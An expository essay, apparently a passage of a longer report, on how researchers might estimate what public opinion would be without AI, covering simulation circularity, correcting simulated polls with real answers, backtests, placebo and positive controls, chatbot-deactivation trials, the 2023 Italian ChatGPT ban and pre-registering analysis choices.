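Researchers can estimate how something has affected the whole world without an unaffected world to compare it with. In 2021, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that the world was about 1.06 degrees Celsius warmer in 2010–2019 than in 1850–1900. Its best estimate of the human contribution was 1.07 degrees, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3. It estimated that natural influences had changed the temperature by between −0.1 and +0.1 degrees.

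The climate estimate is not viciously circular by this test either. The simulated natural climate depends on the sun, volcanoes and physical laws, and would be much the same if greenhouse gases had no effect. In that case, the measured temperature would have stayed close to the simulated one, and the estimated human contribution would have been near zero.

Much of the confidence in climate models comes from evidence outside them. Physicists measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the nineteenth century, long before anyone could simulate the climate on a computer. Greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun should warm both. Balloons and satellites have recorded a cooler stratosphere. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and colleagues used a climate model to predict that the Earth would cool by about half a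 degree, and it cooled by roughly that much.

Researchers estimating opinion in a world without AI can use the same general approach. They can change one influence while holding the others fixed, look for effects that only that influence should produce, and test the simulator on changes whose results they can measure. The 70 survey experiments that GPT-4 predicted well are similar to the Pinatubo test on a smaller scale, because the model had to predict how people would respond to a change.

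But opinion has no laws comparable to the laws of physics. A climate model contains equations for how air moves and absorbs heat, which scientists can test in a laboratory. A language model has only learned patterns in what people wrote, and those patterns may change when the society does. Scientists also have yearly estimates of human carbon dioxide emissions since the eighteenth century, so they know what to remove from a climate model, but nobody has a similar record of AI's influence on conversations about sugar taxes.

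Language models also differ from climate models in that they may have changed people's opinions, and their developers train new models on the results. Apart from the electricity they use, climate models don't affect the temperatures that scientists compare them with. Climate science does have a milder version of the evidential problem, because some groups adjust uncertain parts of their models, such as the behaviour of clouds, with the observed warming in mind. But they can check those adjustments against data from the stratosphere, the oceans and past climates, whereas a no-AI estimate has far fewer independent checks.

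### Which designs pass the test?

A current model told to ignore AI can fail in two ways. It may reproduce the opinions it has learned, so that $k$ is close to 1 and the AI effect always appears small. Or it may subtract the effect that commentators have attributed to AI. If they all wrote that chatbots had raised support for sugar taxes by 5 points, the model might report 5 points whether the true effect was zero or 10.

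The instruction probably removes some of AI's influence, so the design may not fail completely. If $k$ were 52 per cent, the share of hindsight that remained in Li and colleagues' forecasts, a 10-point AI effect would appear as 4.8 points. However, AI's influence on opinion is probably harder to remove than hindsight.

The objection that the method is circular is weakest for a pre-AI model, where it has very little force. The model's answers can't depend on how AI changed opinion after its training ended, while the results of a poll conducted today do. If AI had raised support for the sugar tax by another 5 points, the poll figure would have risen by 5, the simulated figure would have stayed the same, and the gap estimate would have grown by 5.

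However, the gap also includes every other change in opinion since the cutoff. A briefing about later events is supposed to correct for this, but its writer may have learned about those events from AI-influenced sources, which would bring back some of the circularity.

Whether a simulated society avoids circularity depends largely on the model behind its agents and the news they read. Agents that run on a pre-AI model and take their opinions from 2022 surveys start with little AI influence. If they then read four years of real news, they absorb AI's effects on that news. The estimate will still respond to opinion changes caused by private chatbot conversations, but less to changes that AI caused through the media. If half of a 10-point effect came through the media and the agents absorbed all of that half, $k$ would be 0.5.

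The statistical design can avoid circularity even though its records come from the world with AI. It compares how opinion changed among people who saw more AI-made material with how it changed among people who saw less. If the material had no effect, a well-designed model should find none. But the researcher can remove only the influence that the records identify, so any other influence of AI remains in the estimate.

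In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, $k$ varied widely between recommenders. Their neural network's estimates of the shift in users' tastes correspond to a $k$ of about 0.6 for the recommender with a strong influence and about −1.1 for the one with a weak influence. The same method therefore reduced the strong influence and more than doubled the weak one, so a researcher can't measure $k$ once and use it to correct every later estimate.

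### Does a simulated public have any authority?

Running a simulation, even a perfectly accurate one, is not the same as consulting the public. Even if it were certain that 50 per cent of the public would support the sugar tax in the no-AI world, no actual person would have considered the question under those conditions, given an answer or had a chance to change it. Simulated citizens also can't object if a researcher misrepresents them.

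Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem in 1973 about John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what principles people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all, not even a weaker kind. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you didn't know its value. If you learn on Tuesday that it is worth far more, nobody can force you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday because you would have agreed on Monday.

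Someone may support the sugar tax because a chatbot correctly explained how such taxes work in other countries. Even if they would have opposed it without the explanation, that would not justify ignoring their support now.

Defenders can reply that hypothetical wishes sometimes count, as when doctors ask what an unconscious patient would have wanted. But doctors do this because the patient can't answer. The public can be asked directly, so a simulation of its wishes should count for much less.

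A better reply is that the estimate can be used as evidence without counting as a vote. After an accident, a court may estimate what a worker would have earned without the injury to decide how much compensation to award. This doesn't give the hypothetical uninjured worker any authority. Similarly, an estimate that AI raised support for the tax by 10 points could justify investigating how it did so. Investigators might find that chatbots gave people accurate information or repeated a false statistic.

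Ordinary polls have no legal authority either, and Recht argues that it is unclear what they measure, but a simulated public has more serious problems. The people in a poll exist, and a journalist can ask similar people what they meant. Recht observes that researchers with a perfect simulator could create any public they imagined. Someone also has to decide what the no-AI world contains, and a government that disliked current opinion could choose a version whose public shared the government's views.

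Another worry is that leaders might treat simulated opinion as real. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the political communication researcher Jennifer Stromer-Galley fears that leaders will use AI to find out what the public thinks and then reflect the result back to the public. An estimate of no-AI opinion could also become a new way for AI to influence opinion. If newspapers reported that only half the country would "really" support the tax, some supporters might change their minds.

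How much this matters depends on what people do with the estimate. In the same interview, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab describes rules for when political parties could use simulated focus groups, based on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. He considers them safe enough for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance. By similar reasoning, a researcher could use a no-AI estimate to choose which questions deserve a proper study, but it would be reckless to use it to decide whether to repeal a tax.

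Training AI systems to follow no-AI opinion would also give simulated people real power. Mazeika and colleagues have already trained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. If a company trained a widely used chatbot to match the opinions of a simulated no-AI public, the simulated citizens would influence millions of conversations without any real citizen having chosen them as representatives.

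Concern about manipulation doesn't justify replacing people's actual opinions with an estimate of what they would think without AI. Advertising changes how people vote, sometimes by misleading them, and democracies respond with corrections, further elections and rules about advertising. They don't replace the votes with an estimate of how people would have voted without the advertisements.

The estimate could instead go to the real public. A citizens' assembly on the sugar tax could hear that AI may have raised support by 10 points, learn which arguments seem to have caused the rise, and question people who doubt the figure. Its members might decide that a chatbot had misled them, or that its arguments were good and they still want the tax.

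## How could such an estimate be checked?

Pollsters can check a simulated poll by asking real people the same question, and they can use the real answers to correct the simulated ones. This works well for the public that actually exists.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Suppose a researcher simulates 10,000 adults, and 59 per cent of them support a higher minimum wage. The researcher also surveys 100 real people and simulates those same 100. If 53 of the real people say yes but 60 of their simulated counterparts do, the simulation is 7 points too high for them. Taking 7 points off the larger simulation gives 52 per cent. In general,

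$$\text{corrected estimate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat y_j),$$

where $\hat y$ is a simulated answer, $y$ is a real one, $M$ is the number of people in the large simulation and $n$ is the number of real people surveyed. The first term is the average simulated answer, and the second is the average difference between real and simulated answers.

Krsteski and colleagues tested this correction on three questions from American surveys, about how many calories people eat in a day, whether they live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Without correction, four ways of simulating the answers missed the true average by 35 to 86 per cent of its value. Crude baselines, such as picking answers to the opinion questions at random, missed by only 24 per cent. Correcting the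 simulations with 100 human answers cut their errors to 7 to 19 per cent.

A refined version cut them further, to between 2.8 and 5.4 per cent. It multiplies every simulated answer in the formula by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. When $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses only the survey of 100 people. The chosen weights averaged about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the estimates depended mostly on the human answers. At best, the simulation added as much precision as 14 more human respondents would have.

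A gain this small is to be expected. When the simulation is very large, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real answers. In Peng and colleagues' study, the digital twins' answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of their human originals. That would reduce the variance by 4 per cent, equivalent to adding about four respondents for every 100.

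Nobody can survey people from the no-AI world, so the formula's second term can't be measured. Using the simulator's error about today's public instead gives the paired estimate again. That estimate depends on the simulator making the same error in both worlds, however many people the researcher surveys today.

The researcher could instead use the simulator's error in estimating public opinion in 2021, when AI had hardly influenced it. That assumes the error would have stayed the same for five years without AI. Unlike the other assumption, the researcher can test this one on earlier periods.

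### Backtests

A backtest checks a method by using it to predict something that has already happened. For example, a researcher could take a model whose training text ends in 2016, give it information about the next four years and have it simulate the public of 2020. Comparing the results with polls from 2016 and 2020 would show how much the simulator's error changed. Generative AI was not in wide use in those years, so the task closely resembles projecting opinion forward in a world without AI.

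Kim and Lee's tests on the General Social Survey come close to this. Only about half of their predictions for missing years fell within 3 points of the real figure. When they removed whole blocks of related questions, so that the system couldn't rely on near-duplicates, the average error was 5.3 points.

They also scrambled the system's information about the years. This lowered the chance that the system ranked someone who agreed above someone who disagreed only from 0.857 to 0.849. Scrambling the questions lowered it to 0.509, about the same as guessing. Most respondents took part in only one year, so the system may have inferred the period from their other answers. Even so, a high overall score is weak evidence that a method can track change. A better backtest would score the predicted change on each question and compare that score with the one earned by predicting no change.

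Larger models may not solve this soon. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) found that predictions of survey answers from most populations should improve rapidly as models grow. But predictions of Americans' answers in 2019, based on the same people's answers since 1986, improved more slowly.

An error measured on one question may not carry over to another, even a similar one. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared polls with predictions that language models had made almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. All nine models in the Kamala Harris comparison overstated how many people viewed her favourably. Their median prediction was about 60 per cent, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was well above 80. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions, so a correction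 based on them would have left most of the Harris error in place. Web access didn't reliably help. The models were predicting exit polls, while the comparison polls covered different groups of adults and voters, but that difference is unlikely to explain errors as large as those for Harris.

Backtests can also make a method look better than it is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that someone will grade the answer in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search engines leak later knowledge too. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 still prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous during the pandemic.

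A briefing on 2016 to 2020 written today would be shaped by hindsight, because its author knows which events turned out to matter. News summaries published at the time would be safer. The researcher should also test every suitable question in an old survey, not just those on which opinion is known to have moved.

Even a perfect backtest would leave out the hardest part of the task, which is writing a briefing on what would have happened without AI. A backtest on 2016 to 2020 can use recorded events instead. It also doesn't show whether telling a current model to ignore AI removes AI's influence on its answers.

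### Placebo questions and positive controls

Some questions, such as whether people would rather holiday by the sea or in the mountains, can serve as placebos because AI is unlikely to have changed the answers. The estimated AI effect on these should be close to zero. If the estimates for 40 placebo questions are typically 3 points above or below zero, an estimated 3-point effect on opinion about gun laws is very weak evidence of a real effect.

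The set should include questions on which opinion changed a lot before 2022, such as same-sex marriage. A prompt that accidentally makes the simulated public answer like people from 2012 would barely affect the holiday question, but it would produce a large false effect on same-sex marriage.

A simulator whose output stays the same when it is told to remove AI will pass every placebo test, because it will show zero effect on every question. The researcher therefore also needs *positive controls*, cases in which a known influence should produce a known effect. For example, in Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 per cent just before the September 11 attacks to 90 per cent about two weeks later. A researcher could tell a current model that the attacks never happened and ask it to estimate Bush's approval in late September 2001. An estimate near 51 per cent would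 be a success, while 70 per cent would mean that about half of the rise remained.

Those poll results are famous, so this control is too easy. For a harder one, a researcher could train a copy of a model on invented posts about a local issue, in which listeners to a fictional radio station lean slightly to one side. A few posts would mention the station and most wouldn't. The researcher would measure how far the copy's answers had shifted, tell it that the station never existed, and measure how much of the shift remained. This would show how much influence the model retains when most of the text carrying that influence doesn't name its source, as is probably true of AI's influence.

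Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, show why both kinds of test are necessary. They had nine models rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups, answering as men and as women. The men's and women's ratings should match for harmless claims such as "A circle is round" but differ for claims about abortion. None of the nine models got both right. On a six-point scale, one version of GPT-3.5 produced a gap of 0.45 points for the harmless claims and 3.42 for those about abortion. GPT-4 produced no significant gap for either.

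They also checked whether a model's rating for the average person fell between its ratings for men and for women, as it must if the population consists of those two groups. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met this condition for at least 80 per cent of the claims. The check needs no human answers, so a researcher could apply it to a simulated no-AI public. If the national figure lay outside the range of the figures for Democrats, Republicans and independents, at least one of those estimates would be wrong, but a national figure inside the range could still be far from the truth.

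Another test is to ask models with training cutoffs in 2022, 2023 and 2024 to simulate the public of mid-2022, for which real polls exist. If models with later cutoffs gave answers steadily closer to the opinions of later years, later information would be leaking in. That information could be about elections as well as AI, so the test would not isolate AI's influence. Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months, and treat the model's release date as the only strict limit.

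### Trials in which people give up chatbots

Some evidence about AI's influence can be gathered without simulation. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 American ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants, half of them for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.1 standard deviations, and had more contact with people.

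The trial didn't measure political opinion. A similar one could, but it would need many more people. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is 15 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. A simple trial with two equal groups would need about 4,900 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point difference, and about 78,000 for a 1-point difference. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand would reduce these numbers.

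The participants also weren't typical of the public. They used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for 40 dollars a week. In the 14-day group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the others, and about a fifth of those who completed it had broken the rules.

A more basic limit is that giving up chatbots for two weeks is not the same as never having had them. Someone persuaded by a chatbot in 2024 may well still hold the new opinion. Some participants turned to friends, relatives or colleagues instead of AI, and those people may have got their answers from a chatbot. A trial in which whole villages or circles of friends abstained together would remove some of this indirect influence, but participants would still read national news and posts by people elsewhere.

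The result also depends on what people use instead of AI. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that chatbots and web searches raised political knowledge to the same extent in Britain. The chatbots therefore helped compared with looking nothing up, but not compared with the searches people might have made without AI.

Such trials would be most useful for testing a simulator. A researcher could publish the simulator's predictions of how each opinion would change after a month without chatbots, then run the trial. This is probably the closest measurable test of whether a model can estimate the effect of removing AI. Accurate predictions would still show only that it can estimate the direct, short-term part of that effect.

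### Bans, launches and survey trends

Governments and companies sometimes change access to AI for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Italy suspended ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023 because of privacy concerns. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. A researcher with opinion polls from before and during the ban could compare how opinion changed in Italy with how it changed in similar countries.

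Many Italians kept using AI, however. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) finds a large but brief fall in programmers' output, and attributes the recovery to users getting around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, also stayed available. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains that evading the ban reduces its measured effect, because the average includes people who never lost access.

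The dilution would be severe for opinion. Suppose one Italian adult in ten used ChatGPT, half of them got around the ban, and losing access changed the opinions of the rest by 4 points. The national figure would move by

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 0.2 \text{ points},$$

which no ordinary poll could detect. A short outage would be even less informative.

The release of a new feature can provide a similar comparison. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses this date to study web traffic because individual households couldn't choose when the change happened. The same design could show whether the search feature changed opinion among existing users, but not how ChatGPT had already affected their opinions.

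A researcher could also compare regions where many people use chatbots with regions where few do. Suppose support for a policy rose by 7 points where 60 per cent of adults use chatbots and by 5 points where 30 per cent do. Extending that trend in a straight line to a region with no users gives a rise of 3 points, which the researcher might attribute to causes other than AI. But if those 3 points came from AI-written posts that people read in every region, the comparison would miss that effect. Regions with few users may also be older, poorer or more rural, and so respond differently to the same news.

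Survey trends follow the whole public, so they include AI's influence on people who encounter it only through others. Their weakness is that they also include all other influences on opinion. The Swiss study *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* had only two surveys, one before and one after ChatGPT's launch, so it had no earlier trend to extend.

Comparisons of behaviour before and after ChatGPT's launch conflict, even when websites record that behaviour exactly. Earlier studies found that posting on question-and-answer sites and advice forums fell by 2.6 to 25 per cent. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found an increase of 5.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from a 3.4 per cent fall to a rise of about 14.5 per cent. The paper is a good model for opinion research because it lists which earlier results the interval rules out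 and states that its design can't reliably detect a fall as small as 2.6 per cent.

Trials and bans can isolate AI's direct influence on opinion, but they miss most of the influence that spreads through society. Survey trends include that wider influence but mix it with other causes of opinion change. A simulation would be useful if it could connect the trial results to the trends. If it predicted the trial results well but gave a national effect far larger than any break in the survey trend, the researcher would have to explain what had offset the rest of the predicted effect.

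### What to fix in advance

The same question and the same model can produce very different results depending on how a researcher sets up the simulation. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales. One measures the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The real people's scores on the two scales had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins tried 252 combinations of model, prompt format, demographic detail and settings for randomness or reasoning effort, and the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

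The most accurate combination of settings gave a correlation of 0.24, but raising only the randomness setting changed it to −0.18. The human correlation is uncertain with 85 people, but every combination simulated the same 85, so chance in choosing people can't explain why their results differ so much.

Cummins then repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' tests, which measured how well simulated answers preserve the links between political and social traits. The original correlation between the simulated and real patterns was 0.72. Across the 53 combinations that produced usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have reported a failure or a striking success depending on the combination chosen.

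Real poll results can eventually show which simulation setup was wrong, but no poll can measure opinion in a world without AI. If reasonable setups gave estimates of AI's effect on opinion from −3 to +6 points, a researcher could pick whichever figure suited them, perhaps without realising it. They should therefore publish the definition of the no-AI world, the question wording, the population frame, the prompts, the list of events and the exact model before running the simulation. A model with downloadable weights is preferable because a company can't alter or withdraw the copy that other researchers use.

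A setup that closely matches one set of human data may fit another poorly. When Cummins chose the best setup for half of the 85 people, its correlation was within 0.003 of the real one, but for the other half it was off by 0.381. In the second study, which had 500 people, the chosen setup generalized much better. A researcher should therefore choose a setup on one large set of old polls and test it on another. The plan should also state how large an error on the backtests, placebos and positive controls would make the researcher abandon the estimate.

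Some choices, such as whether to include a particular election result, have no right answer. For these, the researcher should run every reasonable version of the analysis and publish all the results. If the estimated effect changes sign between versions, the range of estimates matters more than its midpoint.

Repeating the simulation is a much weaker check. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran the same survey on plant-based meat in three successive weeks, with human samples and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the best method of simulating respondents scored 0.86 for week-to-week consistency, almost the same as the human samples' 0.87. But average agreement between simulated and human answers was below 0.50 in nearly every condition. If a second team repeated a no-AI estimate and got the same figure, that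 would rule out a coding mistake or an unlucky run, but the figure could still be wrong.

### How large an effect could be detected?

For a single question, an estimated effect can be distinguished from error when it is about twice the standard deviation of the method's errors. If the simulation retains half of AI's influence, the estimate will show only half of the true effect, so the true effect must be about four times that standard deviation to be detected.

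| Typical error | Smallest true effect that stands out | The same, if half of AI's influence remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 points | 6 points | 12 points |
| 6 points | 12 points | 24 points |

The bottom row is the most realistic at present. Kim and Lee's predictions for years after a question's last appearance were off by an average of 4.9 points, as were GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of economic experiments. If such errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 6 points. Both tasks were easier than estimating opinion in a world without AI.

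AI's effect on opinion may be a point or less for gun laws, the minimum wage and most other long-running political questions. Even a 4-point effect would be too small to detect this way. Detecting an effect on a new policy question is no easier, since simulators have missed real opinion on some of those by more than 12 points.

The best questions for checking such an estimate are about subjects that AI has changed directly but that also make sense in a world without it, such as whether take-home essays are a fair way to grade students. Chatbots can now write these essays, so AI could plausibly have moved opinion by 15 or 20 points. A simulation with a 6-point error could detect a shift that large if it removed most of AI's influence. But an old survey might show the change almost as well, because few other causes could have moved opinion so far in four years.

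A researcher could also look for a small average shift across many questions. If each of 100 estimates had an independent error of 6 points, their average would have an error of only 0.6 points, so an average shift of a little over a point towards the positions that chatbots tend to express would be detectable. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. The simulator may be biased towards the same positions as the chatbots, and averaging would not remove errors that all lie in that direction.
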